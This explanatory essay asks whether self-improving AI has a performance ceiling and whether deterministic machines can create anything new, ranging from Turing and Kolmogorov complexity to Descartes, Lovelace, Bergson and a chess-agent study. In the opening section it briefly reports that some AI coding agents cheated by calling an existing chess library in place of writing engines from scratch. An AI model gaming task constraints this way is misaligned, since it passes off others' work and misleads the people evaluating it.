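# Limits on self-improving machines, and whether mechanical processes can create anything new

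## What would count as a ceiling, and what would count as something new?

A self-improving machine, in practice nearly always a computer program, changes its own design to do better at a stated set of tasks. If the improved version then carries out the next round of improvement, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s that this process would lead to an "intelligence explosion". One objection is that such a machine must stop improving at some level of ability. Another, much older than computers, is that a mechanism can only bring out what somebody put into it, so nothing it produces is really new.

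A program that rewrites its own chess-playing rules raises both doubts. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (language models that can run code and keep files) play chess against Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program whose search they had restricted. After every sixteen training games, the same model reviewed the records and revised the tools and notes available at the start of the next games. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to pick moves, and then fixed it one mistake at a time. After an error left its king under attack, it added a search for moves out of check. After throwing away won positions, it changed how the engine handles repeated positions, since repetition can end a game in a draw. In the harder of two chess settings, on games that the revising model never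 saw, Claude Fable 5's score (a draw counts half) rose from 37.5% at the start to an average of 73.3% over the last five of twenty rounds.

Could it have kept improving, and were the repairs its own ideas? Nobody dictated the repairs, but programmers have long built such features into chess engines. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, found the same mixture of new code and mostly old ideas on a larger scale. They had AI agents build 34 chess engines across 17 programming languages and supplied no chess knowledge. The agents wrote the code from scratch, apart from a few cases where they cheated by calling an existing chess library, but they followed the same conceptual blueprint in every language. Whether that counts as creating something new depends on what "new" means, and whether a machine could keep improving depends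 on what "ceiling" means, so both terms need defining first.

### Mechanical, deterministic, computable

A mechanical process follows fixed rules step by step, with or without a source of random numbers. The standard model comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine with a finite number of internal states and a paper tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The current state and the symbol on the current square settle what happens next: the machine may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and pass into another state. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, and it needs four states. The machine prints 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints 1 and moves right, moves right once more, and is back where it began. (The blank squares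 in between leave room for rough work.)

Turing called this an automatic machine because its state and the symbol before it completely determine each move. He also described "choice machines", whose rules leave some steps open, so that the machine waits for an outside operator to choose. If a coin toss replaces the operator, the machine is still mechanical, because it follows fixed rules (one move for heads, another for tails), but it is not deterministic, because nothing in its rules or on its tape determines which move it makes at those steps.

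Strictly speaking, determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The thesis has to cover the whole world because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, an influence from outside any smaller region, such as the light of a distant star, can arrive later and change what happens there. Similarly, if a program uses a coin toss, its own state does not fix the result, though the state of the program, the coin, the thumb and the air together might. Most software instead takes its "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a seed, and the same seed makes the whole run repeat exactly. So whether a machine is deterministic can depend on where one draws its boundary.

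A result is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer. The number π is computable although its digits never end, because a program can take any whole number n and return the nth digit after finitely many steps. Turing gave an example of an exactly defined number that no machine can compute, so even a deterministic world could in principle contain quantities that no program can work out. Turing also showed that the computable sequences can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but there are too many endless sequences of heads and tails to list this way. A fair coin tossed forever would, with probability one, produce a sequence that no deterministic program could print.

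Turing then wrote each machine's table of rules as a single whole number. The alternating machine becomes a number of 47 digits. A number can go on a tape, and Turing described a universal machine that reads any other machine's description from its tape and prints what that machine would have printed. Apart from its finite memory, every general-purpose computer is a universal machine. Because rules can be data, a program can hold its own text, edit it and run the result without needing a new kind of machine. The chess agent therefore has two layers of rules. Its rules for playing chess change from round to round, while the rules by which the computer carries out instructions stay the same. People who are impressed by self-rewriting tend to look at the changing rules, while people who say that a mechanism only unfolds what went into it are thinking of the fixed ones.

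The halting problem is to write one program that can always determine, from the text and input of any program, whether that program will eventually stop. No such program exists. Suppose one did, called H. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p would stop when given its own text. D runs for ever if p would stop, and stops if p would run for ever. Given its own text, D would stop only if it ran for ever, and run for ever only if it stopped. This is impossible, so H cannot exist. (Turing's own version concerned whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever.) The theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but people may still be able to prove that a particular program stops. A designer who has the full text of a program therefore has no general method for finding out what it will eventually do, and running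 it may never settle the question.

### Three kinds of ceiling

A ceiling is a level of performance that a given process of self-improvement cannot pass, however long it runs. People who say that self-improvement has a ceiling may mean quite different things.

A ceiling may mean an absolute limit on any intelligence, wherever it started. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points to physics, which limits how fast and how efficiently any hardware can compute, and to tasks that have a best possible level of performance. Checkers is solved, so once a player has the optimal move in every position, more intelligence will not improve its play. Chess is finite, so it must also have a best possible level of play. These limits apply to humans too and may lie very far above human ability, so on their own they give no reason to think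 that a machine would stop near the human level.

More often, the claim is that the starting design sets the limit, so this process will get stuck where one with a different start would not. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Run on its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. For AI agents that edit their own code, the usual obstacle is the test used to judge their changes. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a news article about a method for getting round the problem, explains that such agents keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark, and that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the benchmark can distinguish. The chess agents would eventually have met this problem too, because a version that won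 every game against the restricted Stockfish would score 100%, and so would any stronger version.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines improvement relative to an evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge. It calls the process bounded self-refinement when the evaluator is fixed and external, and open-ended recursive self-improvement when the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys study the bounded kind. If a system stops improving in such an experiment, that is weak evidence about machines in general, because the experimenters' choice of test may have set the ceiling.

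Gains can continue forever and still add up to a finite total. Suppose a program gains 10 points in its first round and half as much in each later round as in the one before. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never reaches 20, so the program has a ceiling even though it never stops improving. In general, a first gain of g that shrinks by a constant factor r each round (with r between 0 and 1) adds up to g/(1 − r). But shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. If the rounds bring 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any level, though reaching 200 points takes about 272 million rounds. Growth this slow may be as bad as a ceiling in practice, even though the total has no limit.

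A short record of noisy scores will seldom show which kind of series it belongs to. To summarise their agents' progress, Singh and colleagues fitted the curve

S(C) = S₀ + A · Cʰ / (Cʰ + C₅₀ʰ)

where C is the money spent on learning, S₀ the initial score, A the total rise, C₅₀ the cost at which half the rise has happened, and h a number that controls the curve's shape. This formula levels off at S₀ + A whatever data one puts into it. It is a reasonable way to describe the rounds they ran, and no evidence at all about whether a ceiling lay beyond them.

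Whether a program has a ceiling also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A program that gained 100 Elo points in every round would have no ceiling on that scale. But its expected score against one fixed opponent would rise from 50% when the two are level to 91% with a lead of 400 points, 99% with 800 and 99.9% with 1,200, without ever reaching 100%.

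### Four senses of "new"

Two of the senses come from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she distinguishes ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new to history, meaning that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had them before. Every idea that is new to history is also new to its maker. An idea can be new in either sense without being any good. A page of random letters, for example, is almost certainly new to history but worthless. This is why the common definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity requires a creative product to be valuable as well as new.

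The chess agent's search for moves out of check was not new to history, and it is harder to say whether it was new to its maker. The agent's engine lacked the rule until a mistake prompted it, but the underlying language model had learned from an enormous body of text that very probably included descriptions of chess engines.

In a third sense, a result is new if its designer could not have foreseen it. This sense concerns what the designer knows, and it is compatible with determinism. The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. No finite being inside the world has the computing power to do that, and in chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, prediction can fail even for a small part of the world over a short time. The *Causal Determinism* entry concludes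 that predictability and determinism have no logical connection for agents like us. A program's output can therefore surprise everyone who built it, even though its starting state determined every step.

In the most demanding sense, a result is new only if earlier events did not determine it. In a deterministic world, nothing is new in this sense, including symphonies and the output of machines. In an indeterministic world, this kind of novelty can be very easy to produce, since every toss of a coin would count if nothing determined the outcome in advance.

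The doubt about unfolding relies on this last sense. If nothing reaches a deterministic program from outside, its initial state fixes everything it will ever print. The doubt is usually meant to show that machines cannot invent, meaning that they cannot produce ideas that are valuable and new to history. That conclusion does not follow without a further argument, because an output can be fixed in advance and still be new to history. For example, the definition of π fixes even the digits that nobody has worked out yet, and the first program to compute one of them prints something that no one had before.

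Whether earlier events fixed the result makes no difference to the doubt about ceilings. A machine keeps improving as long as each round brings a change that its present design lacks and that makes it better. At first the change need only be new to the machine, and it may be an idea found in every textbook. Once the machine has taken up the best that people already know, it needs improvements that are new to history. A machine that could only rediscover known ideas would stall somewhere near the top of existing knowledge, so whether it can get past that point depends on whether a machine can create something new.

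### How much a program contains

The complaint that a machine only gives back what went into it sounds like a claim about quantity, and Kolmogorov complexity is one way to make that quantity exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The choice of programming language matters little, because a universal machine can run a translator from one language to another. Switching languages therefore changes K(x) by at most the length of the translator, however large x is.

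A million decimal digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to write out directly, but a program of a few hundred characters can calculate them, so their complexity is at most a few thousand bits. Most sequences of a million coin flips, recorded as 1s and 0s, can't be shortened like this. There are 2^1,000,000 such sequences but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one sequence. So fewer than one sequence in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits, and for nearly all the others, the shortest program more or less contains the sequence and prints it. We can say only that a particular sequence of flips is "almost certainly" one of these, because no program can compute the complexity K(x) of every sequence x. Producing a short program for a sequence shows that it is simple, but there is no general method for showing that a short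 program does not exist.

By definition, a program that runs without input cannot print anything whose Kolmogorov complexity is greater than the program's own length. In this exact sense, the old complaint that machines cannot create anything new is correct. But Kolmogorov complexity does not measure computing time or value. The digits of π have low complexity even if they take a thousand years to calculate, and a file of coin flips will nearly always be more complex than a chess engine of the same size.

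## Why did people come to think that a machine cannot create?

The complaint that a machine only gives back what was put into it is about three centuries older than Kolmogorov complexity. Much of its philosophical support comes from two separate ideas held by the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650): a general principle about causes and a view about what machines can do.

### A cause must contain its effect

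In *Meditation III* (1641), Descartes claimed that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing, meaning everything that brings it about, must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. Otherwise, part of the thing would have come from nothing. By this principle, a stone can begin to exist only if its cause already contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Likewise, heat needs a cause at least as perfect as heat.

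Descartes thought that reality comes in degrees. A property such as a shape ranks lowest, because it depends on the thing that has it. Finite things such as stones and minds rank higher, and an infinite being ranks highest. He held that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, and that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the thing the idea represents. He had an idea of an infinite, all-knowing God. He reasoned that he could not have produced this idea himself, because he was finite, and concluded that God exists.

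Taken strictly, this ranking does not rule out a simple tool producing an elaborate one, since both are finite. The principle affects machines only if intricacy counts as a kind of reality, as Descartes thought it did. Brown (2023), in *Nature, Artifice, and Discovery in Descartes’ Mechanical Philosophy*, quotes his example of a person who has the idea of a very intricate machine. The intricacy must come from somewhere, perhaps from a real machine the person once saw, from a knowledge of mechanics, or from a very subtle intelligence. If a machine has no intelligence of its own, any intricacy in its products must come from its builder.

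On Brown's reading, only God creates, and an engineer who thinks up a workable machine has discovered a possibility whose author is God. So this principle gives no reason to rank human invention above mechanical invention.

The same reasoning supports the argument from design for God's existence. Eyes and wings are intricate, blind matter contains no such intricacy, and so their cause must be an intelligence that does. Descartes kept God's purposes out of his physics and did not argue this way himself, though he did call living bodies machines made by God. The classic version is in William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802), which compares organisms to a watch found on a heath. Paley even imagined that the watch could make other watches. He thought this would only increase our admiration for the original designer, because the parent watch did not devise the order that it passes on. Anyone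 who credits a program's inventions to its programmer is reasoning as Paley did. (The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later answered the argument for organisms and machines together, by appealing to selection.)

Critics whose objections Descartes printed with the *Meditations* argued that flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which are not alive. He replied that either animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or the sun, rain and earth are not their total cause. He was right to suspect a missing cause for flies, since they hatch from eggs. But his reply also shows that the principle is hard to test, because whenever something rich seems to come from something poor, a defender of the principle can say that part of the cause has escaped notice.

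### Speech, reason and genius

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that could utter words suited to what was done to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and saying that you are hurting it when touched in another. He did not think it could keep rearranging words to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said, as even the dullest person can. He also thought that a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others, because each of its parts suits one kind of action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in all kinds of situations.

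Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, points out that Descartes explained memory, appetite and most bodily movement without any help from the soul. In his physiology, the fluid that flows through the nerves can reshape the brain, so that later responses depend on earlier experience. Even a Cartesian machine can therefore modify itself. But Descartes thought it "morally impossible" for one machine to have enough special parts for all the contingencies of life. Wheeler takes the phrase to mean impossible for all practical purposes. On that reading, Descartes was making a claim about the limits of engineering, which later science could overturn.

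The bet assumed that a wide range of behaviour needs a huge number of parts. Turing's universal machine showed that one fixed set of rules can be enough. Wheeler thought a general-purpose mechanism would instead have trouble picking out, from everything it knows, the few facts that matter at the moment. Language models have since become good enough at this to hold conversations on almost any subject, so the speech test no longer separates people from machines. The action test is stricter because it covers everything people do as well as everything they say.

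Both tests bear on invention, though neither mentions it. If every response needs a part built for it, a machine can never give a response that nobody prepared.

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant defined genius as a talent for producing "that for which no definite rule can be given". Since nonsense can also be original, he added that works of genius must serve as models for others. He thought artists could not explain how their ideas arrived, and so could not teach anyone else to have them. This definition seems to exclude machines, because a mechanical process follows fixed rules and there is therefore a rule for whatever it makes. Kant also required art to come from free and reasoned choice. A honeycomb looks like art, but bees do not deliberate, so he credited the art to their Creator. By the same reasoning, a machine's poem would be credited to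 its builder.

But the rules that Kant's definition of genius excludes are ones a teacher could state. He says that nature gives the rule to art through the genius, which suggests that Homer followed some rule even though he could not have put it into words. A program can be in much the same position. A language model runs on fixed arithmetic, yet nobody can extract a recipe for its poems from its billions of numbers. To exclude the model, we would have to show that genius follows no rule of any kind, and Kant's definition does not show that.

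He also confined genius to fine art. Anyone can learn every step of Newton's physics, he argued, so the greatest scientific inventor differs only in degree from a hard-working apprentice. On this view, science, mathematics and the engineering that a self-improving machine would need could all be done by following rules. Even poetry, he said, needs a mechanical part, which includes metre.

### Machines that composed, and one that played chess

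Jonathan Swift had already mocked the idea of mechanical authorship in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). A professor at the academy of Lagado has a frame, twenty feet square, of wooden blocks that carry all the words of the language. Forty pupils turn iron handles to shuffle the words. Thirty-six of them search the lines for three or four words that might belong together, and dictate these to the other four. The professor believes that this will let even the most ignorant person write books on philosophy, poetry and law. With 10,000 words to draw on, a particular ten-word sentence would turn up by chance once in 10^40 tries. But the pupils can recognise a promising phrase and keep it, which the frame cannot do.

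Musical dice games worked much better because a composer had written the bars beforehand. Johann Philipp Kirnberger published one in 1757, and a publisher issued the most famous in the 1790s under Mozart's name, though his authorship is doubtful. The player throws two dice for each of sixteen bars and looks up the total in a table of ready-made bars. There are eleven possible totals for each bar, which gives 11^16, or about 46 quadrillion, sequences of totals. Almost any waltz made this way will be new, and it will sound acceptable because the composer wrote the alternatives to fit together. The dice contribute at most about 55 bits of information, and the rest comes from the table.

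In 1845 the English inventor John Clark exhibited a machine in London that composed Latin hexameters, the metre of Virgil, at about one line a minute. Each line had six words in the same grammatical order, so it made a kind of sense. One line meant roughly "barbarian bridles at home promise evil covenants". All the words available for a given place had the same pattern of long and short syllables, so every combination scanned. The machine could produce some 26 million lines, which would have taken about fifty years. Clark cannot have read more than a fraction of them in advance, but he had settled the form of every one. The machine had no mechanism for sorting good lines from bad ones or for making the next line better.

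The Turk, a life-sized figure seated at a cabinet with a chessboard, did seem to judge. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1769, and it toured Europe and America for decades. *The Mechanical Turk* (Ashford, 2017) recounts that it was a fraud in which a hidden person played the games, reportedly including wins against Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. Several writers already suspected this when the American author Edgar Allan Poe saw the machine, but Poe thought he could prove it from first principles.

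In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that a mechanism can carry out a calculation because each step follows inevitably from the data and the steps before it. But no chess move follows necessarily from the last one, and spectators disagree about what to play. Even if the Turk's own movements were determinate, he added, its opponent's free choices would disrupt them. He concluded that a mind must be directing the Turk.

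He was right about the Turk, but the argument fails. Although the rules of chess leave many moves open, a player's method can narrow them to one. For example, a player could score every legal move and play the highest, with a rule for breaking ties. The opponent's reply is new data for the next calculation.

Poe also argued that a pure machine would always win at chess. The Library of America (2018) sees this as an exaggerated faith in logical machinery. Perfect play exists in chess, but a machine can still lose by following poor rules for choosing moves without error. Babbage expected machines to play games, and he left plans for one that would play tic-tac-toe. In his 1864 autobiography, he explained how such a machine could choose between two equally good moves in a way that would look free to a spectator. It would take one move if it had won an even number of games so far, and the other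 if the number was odd.

Poe changed his mind about chess fairly quickly. By 1841, in the opening of "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", he treated good chess as mostly attention and memory, and true analysis as the ability to enter an opponent's mind. Ashford suggests Poe may have heard about Babbage's newer machine in the meantime.

### What Lovelace denied

That newer machine was the Analytical Engine. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and it produced tables from starting values that people had to calculate first. The Analytical Engine, which he began to design in 1834 and never finished, would also have subtracted, multiplied and divided, in an order set by a chain of punched cards. He took the idea of the cards from the Jacquard loom, which used them to weave patterns. The engine could have repeated a group of cards, or switched to a different procedure when a specified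 condition arose. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of it in French in 1842. In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation with long notes of her own.

Menabrea's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* opens by dividing mathematical work into a mechanical part, which obeys precise and unchanging laws, and a part that needs reasoning. In Note G, the last of her *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace assigned the engine to the mechanical part. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The engine can carry out an analysis it is given, but it cannot anticipate mathematical truths, and its job is to make available what people already know. She was trying to prevent exaggerated hopes, and she warned just as plainly that people who are disappointed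 in a thing tend to undervalue it.

In Note F, Lovelace stressed that the engine could solve a problem nobody had solved before, as long as somebody knew the steps. It might therefore reach new results that would take people too long to work out. She added that one could make up mathematical laws at random and have the engine work out results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she doubted this would be of much use. She did not count even these unforeseen results as the engine originating anything.

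Her remark about music, in Note A, has the same structure. If someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form the engine could process, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any complexity. The pieces could be new, but people would have supplied the theory of harmony first. She therefore denied only that the engine could supply the method, which is a narrower and more plausible claim than that a machine can produce nothing new.

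Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine and offered no proof about machines in general. In her description, numbers that stand for operations never combine with numbers that stand for quantities, and she did not describe the engine changing its own cards. A modern program can rewrite itself. This may not be a difference in principle, because Turing, as Ashford notes, regarded the Analytical Engine as at least potentially a universal machine. With enough memory and the right cards, it could have imitated a computer that edits its own programs, a possibility Lovelace did not consider.

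Her second sentence does not exclude it either. Readers usually take her to mean that the engine can do *only* what we know how to order, and the context supports this reading. Even on that reading, if people know how to order a machine to learn, it may find methods that they do not have. Turing later made this point as part of his reply to her.

Some modern writers credit Lovelace with more than she wrote. Husbands, Wheeler and Holland (2008), in *The Mechanical Mind*, report that she wrote of the engine's potential to act as a "thinking, reasoning machine". In Note A, she wrote only that, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed anything like the Analytical Engine, just as nobody had proposed a thinking or reasoning machine.

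### Machines as minds and as species

Others had been arguing for mechanism since Descartes's lifetime. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described reasoning as a kind of reckoning, the adding and subtracting of names. He held that all human intelligence is the product of physical mechanisms, and Husbands and colleagues call him perhaps the first real champion of the mechanised mind. If he was right, every poem and theorem is the work of a mechanism, so mechanisms can create. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie drew a similar conclusion in *Man a Machine* (1747), which extended to people Descartes's view that animals are machines. He cited the mechanical flute player and duck built by Jacques de Vaucanson, and thought that a talking machine could no longer be ruled out.

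This tradition's weakness was that it had almost no detail. Hobbes could say that some arrangement of matter thinks, but not which arrangement, or how anyone might build another. His conclusion also depends on materialism, which Descartes rejected.

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, drew on Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He proposed treating machines as a kind of life that develops by descent, so that the small pocket watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of earlier centuries. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he called, perhaps not quite seriously, for machines to be destroyed.

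Butler's picture weakens the idea that a cause must contain its effect. Nobody who built the early clocks had the pocket watch in mind, and its intricacy built up over generations as makers varied the designs and kept what worked. But people both supplied the variations and chose among them, so a defender of Descartes could still trace every improvement to some mind. The obvious objection was that machines do not breed. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional author replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Butler had been more cautious in the letter of 1863, where he observed that machines already helped to make other machines but thought the day when they would court and marry was still very remote.

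## If every event is determined, can anything be new?

Descartes's principle that a cause must contain its effect outlasted his ranking of degrees of reality, because Newtonian physics gave people a new reason to believe something like it. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, Laplace described how the long tail of Halley's comet had terrified Europe in 1456. Three centuries later, the mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would change the timing of the comet's return, and it rounded the sun within about a month of the date he gave. Laplace thought everything else was just as regular. He wrote that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the path looks haphazard only because we don't know its causes. He imagined an all-knowing intelligence for which the future, like the past, would be "present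 in its eyes".

Laplace was describing what such an intelligence would know. Some later writers made a stronger claim, about what the early universe contained. The French philosopher Henri Bergson, in *Creative Evolution* (1907), quotes the English biologist Thomas Huxley, who held that if evolution is true, the existing world "lay, potentially, in the cosmic vapor". A sufficient intellect, Huxley said, could have predicted the animals of Great Britain in 1869 from the properties of the vapour's molecules. The argument that a deterministic world leaves no room for creation depends on this stronger claim:

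1. The complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state.
2. If an earlier state and the laws fix a later state, the later state contains nothing that was not already there.
3. To create something is to bring about something that was not already there.
4. Therefore nobody, and no machine, ever creates anything.

Step 1 may be false. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, some events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, happen by chance, although deterministic readings fit the same experiments. But engineers build computers so that such chance almost never affects the results. The argument therefore still applies to a program that runs without random input, even if the world as a whole is not deterministic.

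### Three philosophers who rejected determinism

Charles Sanders Peirce, Bergson and Carl Hausman accepted that a fully determined world would contain nothing really new. They thought the actual world plainly contains new things, so they concluded that it is not fully determined.

Peirce, an American philosopher and scientist, argued against determinism in "The Doctrine of Necessity Examined" (1892). He first objected that no measurement can show that laws fix quantities exactly, as determinism requires. He compared the precision of the usual measurements of physical constants to that of an upholsterer measuring carpets and curtains. More careful observations, he wrote, always show small departures from the law, which physicists put down to error.

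Peirce then imagined a conversation with a determinist about dice. Peirce says the laws of mechanics are the same for every throw, so they cannot explain why the throws differ. The determinist replies that the dice lay differently in the box. He argues that six numbers describe each particle (three for its position and three for its velocity), and because the count of numbers never changes, neither does the amount of variety in the world. Peirce answers that the determinist must then suppose that all this variety arrived "in one dose, in the beginning", with no explanation. Yet the history of animals, languages, states and fossils shows growth and increasing complexity almost everywhere. Peirce concluded that tiny spontaneous departures from law keep adding variety, and that the laws themselves are something like habits that the universe has gradually formed.

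Peirce admitted that his hypothesis explains irregularity in general but not any particular irregular event. He also admitted that growing complexity "may possibly be an affair of mechanism perhaps". If a mechanism can produce growing complexity, the fossils and languages are not evidence for spontaneity.

Bergson objected that if the future can be calculated from the present, then "all is given" and the passing of time adds nothing. But we experience time as a stream that we cannot go against, and he would not give up the most certain part of experience to suit a theory. For the same reason, he rejected the view, which he found in Leibniz, that things carry out a programme arranged in advance for some purpose. His evidence was what time feels like from the inside, and he did not claim to have a final mathematical refutation of mechanism. A determinist would expect people inside a determined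 world to experience time the same way, since they cannot do Laplace's calculation.

In a later essay, "The Possible and the Real", Bergson recalled an interviewer who asked how he pictured the great play of tomorrow. He replied that if he knew, he would write it. *Hamlet* was possible before Shakespeare wrote it only in the sense that nothing prevented it. People can imagine a complete possible play waiting to become real only because the play now exists. *Creation of the Possible (Bergson)* (2020) quotes his conclusion that the artist "is creating the possible as well as the real". This is a good point, and it also counts against step 2. If *Hamlet* did not exist anywhere before Shakespeare wrote it, it did not exist in the cosmic vapour, even if the vapour was bound to lead to it.

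The American philosopher Hausman developed Peirce's view. His *Eros and Agape in Creative Evolution* (1974) describes "radical creativity", which produces outcomes that are new in kind, unpredictable, and not fully traceable to what came before. An acorn that grows into an oak is not creative, because its end is settled from the start. An artist begins with a vague aim that changes during the work, so the first aim cannot have dictated the result. Hausman called one difficulty with this view the paradox of creativity. The word "spontaneity" seems only to name whatever makes new order possible, and it leaves things we can understand depending on something that resists understanding.

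He is surely right about changing aims, but aims can change without a break in causation. A program can also follow fixed rules to revise its goal as it learns what is achievable. Determinism excludes radical creativity only because Hausman's definition requires an outcome that is not fully traceable to its antecedents.

### Five cells and 1,103 generations

A small deterministic world makes it easier to test whether an outcome that is fixed is therefore "already there". The British mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which became famous in 1970, takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive into the next generation, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. The rules involve no chance, and no player intervenes after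 the starting pattern is set.

The R-pentomino has five live cells: a column of three, one to the left of the middle cell, and one to the right of the top cell. The first step is easy to work out by hand. The middle cell has four live neighbours and dies, the other four survive, and two dead cells at the left-hand corners come alive, which makes six. After that the pattern spreads in ways that are hard to guess. At generation 69 it releases a glider, a five-cell shape that travels diagonally across the grid. When the columnist Martin Gardner introduced the game to the public in October 1970, Conway had followed the R-pentomino for 460 generations and still did not know how it would end. It settles at generation 1,103, with 116 live cells in 25 separate objects of seven kinds. Six of the objects are gliders, which move away for ever, and the rest sit still or blink between two positions.

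The five cells and the rules fix all of this. Step 2 is false if it means that the starting pattern literally contained a glider. If it means only that the glider follows from the start, it adds nothing to step 1. Step 3 then has to mean that creating something requires a result that did not follow from earlier conditions, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Newton's laws give another reason to distinguish determining something from containing it. They work in both directions of time, so the present state of Laplace's universe determines its past as well as its future. If determining something meant containing it, the British animals of 1869 would have contained the cosmic vapour as much as it contained them.

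Some people picture determinism as a film in which we see only the current frame but the later frames already exist. The biologist John Maynard Smith used this comparison in his review of *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books. Even if the later frames already exist, the frame for generation 1,103 is not inside the frame for generation 0. The comparison also does not depend on determinism, since a film can record a series of coin tosses.

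The Game of Life also answers Peirce's argument from growing complexity. One shape turned into seven kinds of object without any spontaneous departure from the rules. But his imaginary determinist was right if we measure complexity by the length of a pattern's shortest description. That length hardly grew, because the starting cells, the rules and the number of steps, 1,103, are enough to recover the whole final pattern.

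Bergson's complaint that time does nothing in a mechanical world looks doubtful too, because someone has to work through the generations to find out what happens. The American philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition on this in "Weak Emergence" (1997). A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale state and rules but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. This explains how a fully determined result can surprise everybody. Proving that a particular pattern has no shortcut is usually hard, though. Weak emergence also doesn't imply value, since the R-pentomino's debris may well be emergent but nobody would call it an invention.

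The British emergentists of the 1920s had gone further, arguing that a world could be determined and still come to have new kinds of properties. Samuel Alexander, in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), thought that Laplace's calculator could work out every future motion but could not know what new qualities would accompany those motions until it had encountered them. C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), imagined a mathematical archangel who could deduce the structure of ammonia but not its smell. Broad held that such properties appear according to fixed laws, which we can learn only by observing the whole.

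Broad doubted that anyone could deduce a compound's properties from those of its elements, but within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds. The smell of ammonia is harder to explain because it involves conscious experience, which philosophers still dispute. Even if Broad was right about smells, his archangel example concerns new qualities in nature, and a person who makes ammonia for the first time does not invent its smell.

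Evolution is a better model of how useful things come about. In *Cumulative Record*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, the psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that originality "can occur in a wholly deterministic system" and offered the variety of living things as a model for it. Nobody knows whether evolution on Earth was wholly deterministic. But a computer simulation of evolution that takes its mutations from a seeded formula is wholly deterministic, and it can still produce designs its programmer never thought of.

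### Which causes would rule out creativity?

Step 3 also has problems. Maria Kronfeldner's *Creativity Naturalized* (2009) argued that creativity is compatible with determinism but conflicts with some particular causes. Her *Explaining creativity* (2017) identified these causes. Originality requires partial independence from the influence of an existing original, so the maker must not simply be copying or repeating a lesson. Spontaneity requires partial independence from what the maker already knew, so the maker must not simply be following a routine. A potter who invents a technique and then uses it to make another pot is not being creative in making that later pot, even though the routine is the potter's own.

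Kronfeldner's example is the German chemist August Kekulé, who reported that he dozed off by the fire, dreamt of a snake seizing its own tail, and woke with the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring. Historians doubt the story, but she uses it only as an illustration. The dream may well have had causes, such as Kekulé's early studies in architecture or a visit to a zoo, but they had nothing to do with benzene. The idea came from outside the problem he was working on, which is different from coming from nothing. In her account, coincidences of this kind explain the novelty that Hausman tried to explain with a break in causation.

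This matches how people usually judge inventors. They count evidence of copying against a claim to have invented something, but not evidence that earlier events shaped the inventor. It also gives a plausible result for the AI agent that added a search for moves out of check to its chess engine. The underlying language model had very probably learned from descriptions of chess engines, so there was probably a causal link to an original. If so, the repair fails the test of originality because of where the idea came from, and it would still fail if some events happened by chance.

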